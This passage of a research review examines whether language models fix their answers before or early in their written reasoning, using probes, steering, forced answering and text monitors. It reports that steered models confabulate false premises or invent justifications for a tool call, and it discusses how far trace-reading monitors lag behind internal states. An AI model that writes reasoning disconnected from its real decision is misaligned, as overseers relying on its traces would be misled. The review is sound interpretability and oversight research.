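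They report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question that the model went on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it went on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three "yes" questions score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and two "no" questions score 0.2 and −0.3, the ranking is right for five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The AUC compares different questions, so it doesn't measure how firmly the model's answer to any one question is fixed.

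| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

These scores are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test questions, but the differences between tasks are much larger than this bias. Logical deduction has the lowest scores, and it is also the task where writing a trace helped most. For example, it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The researchers infer that models work out these answers while they write. Gemma 2 2B fits this account less well, because its answers on logical deduction were the hardest in the table to predict, yet writing a trace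 barely changed its accuracy there (62.4% without, 62.2% with).

### The same test on reasoning models

An early answer would be more surprising in models trained to reason at length, because they have more opportunity to change course. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, chose whether to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. They tested each model on two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A probe on the hidden states just before the trace predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 in all four tests and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the trace and then recovered. The prediction before the trace matched the one at the end in over 80% of cases.

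Refusals are similarly predictable. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four reasoning models harmful and harmless requests. They used the hidden state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. When they applied probes to the prompt, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end.

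Predictions were less accurate when the outcome depended on a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They tried to predict, before the model began its trace, whether the hint would make it switch its answer. The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 across three models. These predictions were about as good as those of a small language model that read the finished trace, at least when the task was to distinguish answers that switched to match the hint from answers that would have matched it anyway.

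In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that a model's decision could barely be predicted before the trace. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. Before the trace, a probe on the hidden states predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, little better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. After the trace, the probe's AUC was 0.976.

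Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the same model to give its decision directly, without a trace. For this version, a probe on the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone, so the method can detect an early decision in this task when there is one. The 0.976 is harder to interpret because by the end of a trace the model has often written out what it will do, and a probe may pick that up from the text. But the trace clearly affected behaviour. Without one, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first.

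### Features of the question

The hidden states at the end of the prompt depend only on the prompt. Random sampling begins after that point, so a model that answers the same question twenty times starts from the same hidden states each time. A probe at that position therefore reads some property of the question as the model has processed it. That property might be a decision, or only something that tends to go with one answer.

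Without the text-only comparison, the 0.664 in *Why2Speak* might have been mistaken for a weak early decision. Mendi and Bent also found that mixing conversations from different sources inflated the scores before the trace, because a probe could learn to recognise the source. They therefore tested within one family of conversations at a time. Their result held for three-line reconstructions but not for complete conversations, where they found a modest early signal beyond what the text alone could predict.

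The other studies of reasoning models have weaker controls. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues include no classifier that is given only the request. Some of their requests come with no tools and others with irrelevant ones, so a probe could do well by detecting this. Ri and colleagues do have a text control, which was near chance for most models, but it uses only the first word of the trace. It rules out that word as a giveaway of the outcome, but not the wording of the request. They acknowledge that some prompts may be so clear that the right decision is trivial.

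A second probe in *Why2Speak* shows that a model can represent the situation without having decided what to do about it. Before the trace, the hidden states contained little information about whether the model would speak, but they did contain information about what was wrong in the conversation. Every conversation in the data has one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. The probe identified the kind of gap with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the trace, compared with 0.20 for chance and about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the trace, balanced accuracy had fallen to 0.335.

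The anachronism scores are harder to explain away. With a trace, Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of these questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that had picked up only the correct answer would have done much worse, because the model answered about a third of the questions wrongly. The direction must therefore track the model's judgement, including its mistakes. But it could still be picking up whatever misleads the model, such as the mere mention of technology.

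*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* suggests that its probes more likely pick up general concepts such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer, than a state that means "my answer is A". The paper allows calling such a concept a pre-committed answer, though this stretches the term, because a model could represent a sentence as implausible and still weigh that against other things.

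*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their future behaviour separately from behaviour already in the text. Researchers often find a direction by comparing texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't, which gives them a direction that detects the behaviour in the text. The probes in this section are at least aimed at future behaviour, because the researchers behind them grouped the prompts by what the model did later.

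### A leaning that the trace can overturn

Even if a probe reads the model's own view of the answer, that view might be a first leaning that the model would give up if the trace pointed the other way. Jo (2026) studied this in *Committed Before Reasoning* by asking Qwen3-8B a single question. A user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Letting it write a long trace first barely helped.

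Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about a model's hidden states. Jo asked it whether the model was going to say walk or drive. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. The model recommended driving in six of the 22 runs, and the oracle's answer had been "walk" in five of those six. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it.

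This is weak evidence about the moment before the trace. Most of the positions Jo tested lie inside the trace or the answer. At the one position before both, the oracle output "walk" for only 6 of the 16 runs that ended that way, and the rise towards the recommendation was not statistically significant. The baseline is also lenient, since any question about a 100-metre trip might make the oracle output "walk", whatever the model is about to recommend. The oracle's output also depends heavily on the wording of the question. Where the model was already writing "walk", the oracle correctly identified this in 11 of 16 runs with the question above, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked more openly what answer the model would give.

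The model's answers are better evidence of an early leaning. Jo ran ten versions of the experiment, with different instructions and with or without a long trace, and sampled 20 runs of each. In every version, at least 17 of the 20 runs ended in "walk". Each run that ended in "drive" began from the same hidden states as at least 17 runs of the same version that ended in "walk", so those states made "walk" very likely but did not determine the answer.

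Removing or replacing the trace is a more direct way to test how firm an early answer is. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* did both, using 50 correct answers per model and task. It first replaced the trace with an ellipsis and made the model answer. It then gave the model a copy of its own trace with small edits that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

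| | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social acceptability | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the trace | 0.988 to 1.000 | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Change in accuracy from writing a trace (percentage points) | −10.4 to +11.8 | −0.2 to +24.2 | −1.4 to +2.6 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Answers that changed without the trace | 2% to 14% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 2% | 10% to 52% |
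| Answers that changed with a misleading trace | 52% to 78% | 18% to 40% | 10% to 38% | 16% to 54% |

Answers about anachronisms were almost perfectly predictable and usually stayed the same when the trace was removed, but a misleading trace changed more than half of them in every model. The researchers describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", which seems right. Sports questions gave an odder result. A probe could predict, with an AUC of 0.956, what Gemma 2 9B would answer after reasoning, yet 52% of those answers changed when the model had to answer without a trace. An answer can evidently be highly predictable and still depend on the trace.

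Refusals show a similar pattern. Ri and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times with a trace and 32 times without. The majority outcome was the same both ways for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. For the rest, having a trace changed the majority outcome, though no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

### Steering the answer and reading the new trace

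Steering is meant to show that the direction a probe finds affects the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added the probe's direction w, multiplied by α, to the model's hidden states at every token after the prompt. A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20 as long as the output remained readable. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

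Steering along w always flipped more answers than steering along random control directions. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random directions had little effect on them. In the smaller models, random directions flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if steering left the model guessing between two options.

The traces changed along with the answers. When asked about a sentence on Lionel Messi, one steered model wrote that he is a basketball player and drew a conclusion consistent with that. The researchers call this confabulation, meaning that the trace contains a false premise that supports the new answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected a statement saying so.

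They argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, since the model has to choose falsehoods that fit the conclusion. But their own check on the labels complicates this argument. Of 200 randomly chosen traces with flipped answers, a language model classified 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that much of the effect was plain disruption.

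The method worked less well on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there steering flipped barely more answers than the control did.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with tool calls. They report flipping the model's decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of requests. At the strongest settings in their main results, adding the direction made GLM-Z1-9B call a tool in 79% of BFCL cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, but in only 21% of When2Call cases. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53% and 62%. Subtracting the direction to prevent a call flipped the decision in 11% to 58% of cases. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task didn't flip any decisions.

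In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model writes that it can't play music. With steering, it writes that the user may want the song, that the available function sets the volume, and that the correct action is therefore to set the volume to 100. Two language models acted as judges and compared steered traces with the originals. In 58 When2Call cases, steering switched Qwen3-4B to calling a tool and the judges agreed on a label. Of those traces, 53 contained invented support, such as made-up facts or intentions. The other 5 mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

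This rationalisation is much less common when steering prevents a call. In most of those cases, Qwen3-4B's trace on When2Call became longer and more hesitant, and GLM-Z1-9B's trace on BFCL went back and forth between the two options. Some traces also grew much longer without any change in the decision. When steering failed to prevent a call by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the traces were on average 2.3 times as long as the originals.

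The strongest steering flipped 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model answered without a trace, compared with 26% to 62% when it reasoned first. If the trace only justified a choice already made, steering should work about as well without it. Steering may work partly by changing what the model writes, which then changes the decision. But a longer output also gives steering more tokens to act on, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

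### When the push is stronger than anything natural

Since w = μ(yes) − μ(no), adding it once (α = 1) moves the average "no" state to the average "yes" state. The Messi example used α = 8, which moves the state eight times the distance between the two averages. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who define their direction in the same way, used strengths from 4 to 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested directly whether this matters. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but scrambled the pairs so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Replacing the scrambled examples with correct ones changes the model's hidden states. Steering could also restore the right answers, but the steering vectors that did so were 77 times as long as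 the median change from correcting the examples in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Steering with vectors the size of that change did little. Copying in the hidden state from the correct prompt at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at all the remaining layers.

So strong steering can produce an answer without recreating the state from which the model normally produces it. Shih and colleagues studied only two combinations of model and task, neither of which involved a decision before a trace. But the steering studies above rely on the same inference, that if steering changes the answer, it has recreated a natural decision state.

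*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains when unnatural states are a problem. Suppose the next step of the network multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W. A change v is harmless to that step if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Other changes can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the researchers expected. Comparing the chosen direction with random or unrelated ones shows that it is special, but it may still work through a route the model doesn't ordinarily take.

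Another experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that a convincing test is possible. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then altered the hidden state at one written state without changing the text. If the model was using that value, it should apply the next move to the altered value. It did so in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the alteration had only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

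Neither of the steering studies on early answers has a test like this, and neither limits steering to the last token before the trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* steers through the whole trace and the final answer, and the researchers accept that this may partly act on the choice of answer token itself. Esakkiraja and colleagues steer while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. When steering flips a decision, that is good evidence that the direction can influence the decision, but much weaker evidence that the state before the trace normally fixes it.

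### Where early fixing is established

The strongest evidence that the answer is fixed before the trace begins comes from small instruction-tuned models judging social acceptability. A probe predicted their answers almost perfectly, writing a trace barely changed accuracy, and at most 2% of answers changed when the trace was missing. Even a misleading trace changed only a minority of answers. For these questions, it's reasonable to say that the answer is usually fixed before the model starts to write. The steering results add little to this evidence.

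Answers about anachronisms also seem to form early, but they are easy to overturn. Refusals by reasoning models are in between. For most of the prompts that Ri and colleagues tested, the usual outcome was the same with or without a trace, but many of these prompts may have been easy to judge. For sports questions and tool calls, the evidence supports only the claim that the model leans strongly toward an answer before the trace begins.

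The evidence doesn't establish that the answer is fixed early when the model has to combine several pieces of information. Logical deduction is one such task, although the low AUC there could partly reflect a probe that is too simple. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) provides a clearer case. In its synthetic task, a model has to apply a chain of rules to find the right one of several candidates. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of these problems with a written trace, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified its final answer only 17.8% of the time, where chance was 18.0%. Larger probes did no better on new problems. Han and colleagues caution that a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, and that a probe within a trace can pick up the word the model is about to write rather than its decision.

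## How early within a trace does the model settle on its answer?

A model that hasn't fixed its answer before the trace might still settle on one after a few sentences and then write several more pages. Researchers call the later text performative reasoning if it reads as deliberation even though measurements suggest that the answer is already settled. The term doesn't imply that the model is trying to mislead anyone. To measure performative reasoning, researchers need to estimate when the model internally settles on an answer and when a reader could tell from the text that it has.

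### Three predictions from the same unfinished trace

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made both estimates for two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from two collections. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that often need several steps of reasoning. The researchers cut each trace off at many points and, at each point, used three methods to predict which option the model would eventually choose.

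One method was an attention probe. An ordinary probe reads the hidden state of a single token, but an attention probe reads the states of all the tokens so far, at one layer. In a simple version, it computes

z = Σ wᵢ hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the hidden state for token i, and the weight wᵢ is larger for the kinds of token that the probe has learned to look for. It then predicts the answer from z. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on MMLU traces cut off at random points, and they report the best layer. They tested the probes on 528 new MMLU questions and, without retraining, on 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond.

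They also used forced answering. They inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the opening of a formatted answer, and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. The remaining prediction came from a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that saw only the text. They told it to infer the model's eventual choice without solving the question itself, and to return "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option.

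On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% as soon as the prompt ended, and the probability stayed that high throughout the trace. But R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

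### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues summarise this contrast in a performativity rate. They fit a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace, take the slope at every 5% of its length, and average the difference between two methods:

rate = |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|.

Suppose that the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over the trace and the monitor's rises from 30% to 95%. The probe gains 0.12 and the monitor gains 0.65, so their average slopes per full trace differ by 0.53. If both had gained the same amount, the rate would be 0. The measured rates were:

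| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the difference between the two collections is very large. Training the probe on MMLU can't fully explain it, because forced answering needs no training and gives almost the same rates. For GPT-OSS, the rate on the harder questions is still about half the rate on the easier ones.

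The rate can be low even if the model didn't need its whole trace, because it only compares how fast the two methods improve. If they improved equally fast, the rate would be 0 even with the probe well ahead of the monitor throughout. Boppana and colleagues also tested early exit, stopping the trace once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and using the probe's answer. This cut R1's tokens by 68% on MMLU with a 95% threshold, and by 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold, while keeping 97% of its accuracy on each. Their abstract gives different reductions, of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Even on the questions where they describe R1's reasoning as genuine, much of the text came after the answer was fairly predictable.

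The rate also depends on the monitor. It was instructed that returning "N/A" was better than guessing too early, and a monitor that guessed sooner might have closed some of the gap on MMLU. The text may also leave out the model's preference without expressing false doubt. Boppana and colleagues suggest that training makes this omission likely, because rewarding correct answers encourages relevant text but gives the model little incentive to be brief or to state its conclusion early.

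### Smaller models settle later

If easy questions lead to more performative reasoning, a weaker model should show less of it on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four smaller models trained to imitate R1. Averaged over the whole trace, the best probe's accuracy was 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the trace.

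This fits the idea that a question can require only recall from a large model but several steps of work from a small one. But problems with the probes may explain part of the trend. For the 14-billion model, probes at most layers failed to find the answer, and the researchers suspect unstable training. The smaller models also differ from R1 in base model and training as well as size.

In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the trace, while the probe's rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted mid-reasoning may give whatever answer its current line of work makes plausible. The interruption can therefore change the answer that forced answering is meant to measure.

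### What forced answering can show

Forced answering shows that the trace so far is enough for the model to produce a particular answer. Studies differ in which answer they look for and whether that answer has to persist. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes the correct answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the answer it currently prefers.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, look for the correct answer. They define the commitment point c as the first step after which the forced answer is correct, and they count every later step as performative. For a trace of T steps, the performative share is

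(T − c) / (T − 1).

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which the forced answer must be correct at that point and at every later one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead look for the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its forced answer. They compare these forced answers with the model's final answer, whether or not that final answer is correct.

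These rules can give very different results for the same trace. In this invented example, C is both the correct answer and the model's final answer.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | A | C | B | C | C | C | C |
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Under Parekh and Goyal's rule, the model commits at step 1, so all seven later steps count as performative. Under the stricter rule, it commits at step 5, so three of those seven steps (43%) count as performative. If commitment is placed at the largest jump in confidence, which is at step 7, one step does (14%). A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a rule that accepts the first correct answer will often date commitment too early.

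*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that, on arithmetic problems, the model usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of the trace. Probes could read information about carried digits more accurately at the prompt than within the trace, so useful information was available well before then.

A rule based on the correct answer also can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. If no forced answer is correct, Parekh and Goyal score the trace zero, and they acknowledge that such a trace may contain either a real search or a repetitive loop. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined errors directly in a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of the model's wrong answers, the option it eventually chose had taken the lead by the middle of the trace and kept it. Models can therefore settle early on a wrong answer,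 but most of this model's errors took longer.

Parekh and Goyal measure temporal faithfulness, meaning whether the model keeps writing after the answer is recoverable. They distinguish this from logical faithfulness (whether the written premises entail the answer) and causal faithfulness (whether the visible steps caused the internal computation). A valid proof followed by a long restatement would do badly on the temporal measure and well on the logical one. As mentioned earlier, making the model answer may itself trigger the calculation.

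Forced answers can also be unstable. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a close reading of 40 traces, which included cases where extra reasoning made forced answers worse or less consistent. In those cases, the forced answer often switched between right and wrong while the answer written in the trace stayed the same. A change in the forced answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model has settled on a different answer.

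Training a model to leave out the later steps could test whether they are padding. Parekh and Goyal did this by withholding the reward from traces that a probe marked as performative. On programming problems, the share of marked traces fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, but the traces became only 4% shorter. In the final test, the model solved 18.3% of 131 problems, compared with 21.4% for a model trained in the usual way. The difference is only four problems, with one training run per model, so these results can't show whether the missing text was useful.

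### Early commitment on problems where the trace helps

Scalena and colleagues studied three open models on maths, logic and science problems. They excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so questions it could answer from memory don't explain their results. Gemma 4 26B still often reached its final answer after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the collection of problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the range was 43% to 68%. They conclude that how early a model reaches its answer depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

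In gpt-oss-20b, the change was usually abrupt. The largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often took the model from no confident answer to its final one. In some traces, the model was confident in other answers first, and these traces were more than twice as long. This is some evidence that the model considered real alternatives before it settled.

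To see whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues added or subtracted small amounts from some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. Altering half of the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Scalena and colleagues also removed everything after the boundary in the runs with altered early numbers, so the model had no later text in which to recover. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text can still affect the outcome, at least when it contains errors. They also warn that the text after the boundary could do things that forced answering doesn't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

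### A measure based on the next token

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report widespread mismatches in timing between models' hidden states and their written reasoning. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks, including maths, planning and science. At the end of each step, they checked whether the hidden states favoured the correct answer and whether the text had already mentioned it. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

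They then used five detectors to classify the mismatches. Of 168,302 detections, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, in which the internal measure had stabilised but the model kept writing. They interpret most of this text as written after the model had committed to an answer.

Li and colleagues measure the model's internal commitment with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion of hidden states into next-token probabilities to earlier layers. They count the model as committed if the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3. They checked the results against two related methods, which mostly agreed, but these also test for the correct answer.

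This measure relies on the model's prediction of the next token, which after a complete sentence is usually something like "So" or "Next", even if the model has settled on an answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model had to find the minimum of an expression. Its second step contained the full derivation of the value 16, but the measured probability of the answer at that step was 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 at the next step, which stated that the minimum was 16. Li and colleagues accept that the measure may reflect commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

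Scoring the correct answer creates another problem. If a model commits to a wrong answer at once and never mentions the right one, both checks are negative at every step, so the trace gets a perfect agreement score. The text check also looks for any mention of the right answer, so a trace that mentions it only to reject it counts as having reached it.

A step is labeled "confabulated" if the two checks disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02, even if the probability is low. The label therefore includes steps where the text has already mentioned the correct answer while the internal measure stays near zero, which is the opposite of early commitment. Such steps may be common. Li and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of the confabulated steps are in traces where the internal measure did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU,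 the figure is 99.4%, and the text tended to reach the answer first.

A closer analysis of 1,704 confabulated steps found that the correct answer had an average probability of 0.851 and that the committed answer never changed. Those steps fit the description, but they are fewer than 2% of the roughly 103,000 steps in the study, and if they are typical, their figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. The agreement scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain by when models decide. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 0.895 with 7 billion parameters, 0.193 with 14 billion and 0.897 with 32 billion. The way a model formats its answers could produce this pattern.

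Li and colleagues also cut traces off at confabulated steps and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same traces at random steps. However, they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, which favours this result. The advantage over a neighbouring step was 2.8 points overall, with no advantage on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond.

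Replacing the text of a confabulated step is a better test. Swapping in unrelated text from another trace lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 points for the same swap in a neighbouring step. This suggests that the wording of many such steps has little effect on the answer. The 58.0% figure is much weaker evidence that models had settled on their answers beforehand.

### When a probe reads the next option

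The same ambiguity affects probes trained on the model's own answer. A trace that compares several options names them repeatedly, and just before the model writes a name, its hidden states have to make that name likely. A probe that outputs "B" might be detecting a decision for B or just that "B" is about to appear.

Han and colleagues separated the next candidate mentioned from the final answer in the synthetic task described earlier, in which one of several candidates is right. They used 353 correct traces from Qwen3.5-4B that mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before the first wrong mention, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned (M) and another of the same design to predict the final answer (F). M and F always differ at this position, so a probe can't score well on both by detecting a single candidate.

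The first probe identified the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966. The second identified the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.221. To compare these figures, Han and colleagues subtract what guessing would achieve and define the emission gap as

gap = [Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(F) − E(1/K)].

K is the number of candidates in a problem, and E is the average over all problems. Guessing the final answer succeeds once in K tries. The baseline for the next mention is higher, because a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would have K − 1 candidates left to guess from. The baselines were 0.234 for the next mention and 0.186 for the final answer, so

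gap = (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697.

Han and colleagues report 0.696 (interval 0.648 to 0.744), which differs only by rounding. Nearly all the readable information at this point was about the candidate the model was about to name. The result was similar at three earlier layers, and Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.575.

They also probed for the final answer around its first mention in the trace's conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the mention, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, which is chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. The fall suggests that the rise doesn't show the model making up its mind, because a decision shouldn't fade as soon as the model has written it down.

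The probe for the final answer might have been too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added a known answer signal to the hidden states. With a tenth of the full dose, the probe's accuracy was 0.317, well above the 0.221 without it. So the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model may encode its answer in some other way.

In another experiment, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. This fits the view that these states control which name comes next but not the decision, though the experiment was exploratory. They also tried to steer the answer with the probe. As a check, they steered at a position where it should have worked, but none of 400 answers changed, so they draw no causal conclusion from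 the steering.

### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B. They used an attention probe over the whole trace so far, as in *Reasoning Theater*, and tested it on MMLU questions. They examined every position where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. The probe for the final answer was 0.628 more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the next mention was 0.230 more accurate. The final-answer gain was larger by 0.398 (interval 0.336 to 0.459) across 467 questions.

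The final answer is easier to predict than the next mention because it stays the same throughout a trace. But the final-answer probe already beat the baseline by 0.402 before the trace had referred to any option by letter, so it wasn't relying only on nearby text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe's output matched the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. These results support the claim in *Reasoning Theater* that a model's own answer can be readable before it appears in the text, but they don't show when the model settled on it.

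A test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to imitate R1 was inconclusive. On MMLU-Redux, a probe a quarter of the way through the trace predicted the final answer with an accuracy of 0.294, barely above the baseline of 0.267. Just before the first mention of another option, probes predicted that option with an accuracy of 0.794 and the final answer with an accuracy of 0.303. However, a control with shuffled labels scored 0.426 instead of the expected score of about a third, because models tend to discuss the options in order. Han and colleagues therefore don't count this test as support for their main result.

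### Difficulty, task and probe design

Probe design has the clearest effect, because it can change the result for the same model and questions. On R1's MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues averaged 87.98% accuracy with the attention probe and 31.85% with a linear probe on single tokens, where chance was about 28%. They infer that the answer is represented at particular tokens rather than continuously.

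Those tokens may include the question. In R1, the answer was readable above chance while the model was still processing the question, and an attention probe can use those early states at any later point. Its high accuracy halfway through a trace therefore doesn't show that the model is still using the answer there. This could also explain why the imitation model with 7 billion parameters gave such different results in the two studies. Han and colleagues' probe could use only the last 64 tokens, while the probe in *Reasoning Theater*, which had an average accuracy of 64.5%, could use all the tokens up to that point.

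Boppana and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the probe works out answers for itself. They trained a second probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. But random labels give a probe nothing to learn that would carry over to new questions, so the second probe would have scored at chance whether or not the first was working out answers for itself. The first probe's agreement with forced answering is more convincing, because forced answering uses the model's own output.

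Difficulty probably explains much of the contrast in R1, where two methods agree and the rates differ more than thirtyfold. But MMLU and GPQA-Diamond also differ in how much they depend on recall, so the comparison doesn't isolate difficulty. Difficulty also doesn't determine the result across models. On the same GPQA-Diamond questions, the rate was 0.012 for R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, which supports Scalena and colleagues' view that the model matters a great deal.

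The type of task seems to matter too, but nobody has measured its effect separately. Han and colleagues tried to isolate it by testing two models on both the synthetic task and MMLU with the same kind of probe. On the synthetic task, the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably in either model, so there were no valid results to compare. In an exploratory analysis of MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed a stronger signal at one layer for the final answer than for the next mention, the reverse of what the same model had shown on the synthetic task. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the reversal. But the prompt, the positions, the probe and the use of reasoning mode had all changed along with the task, and any of them could have contributed.

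## Does the trace state the real causes of the answer?

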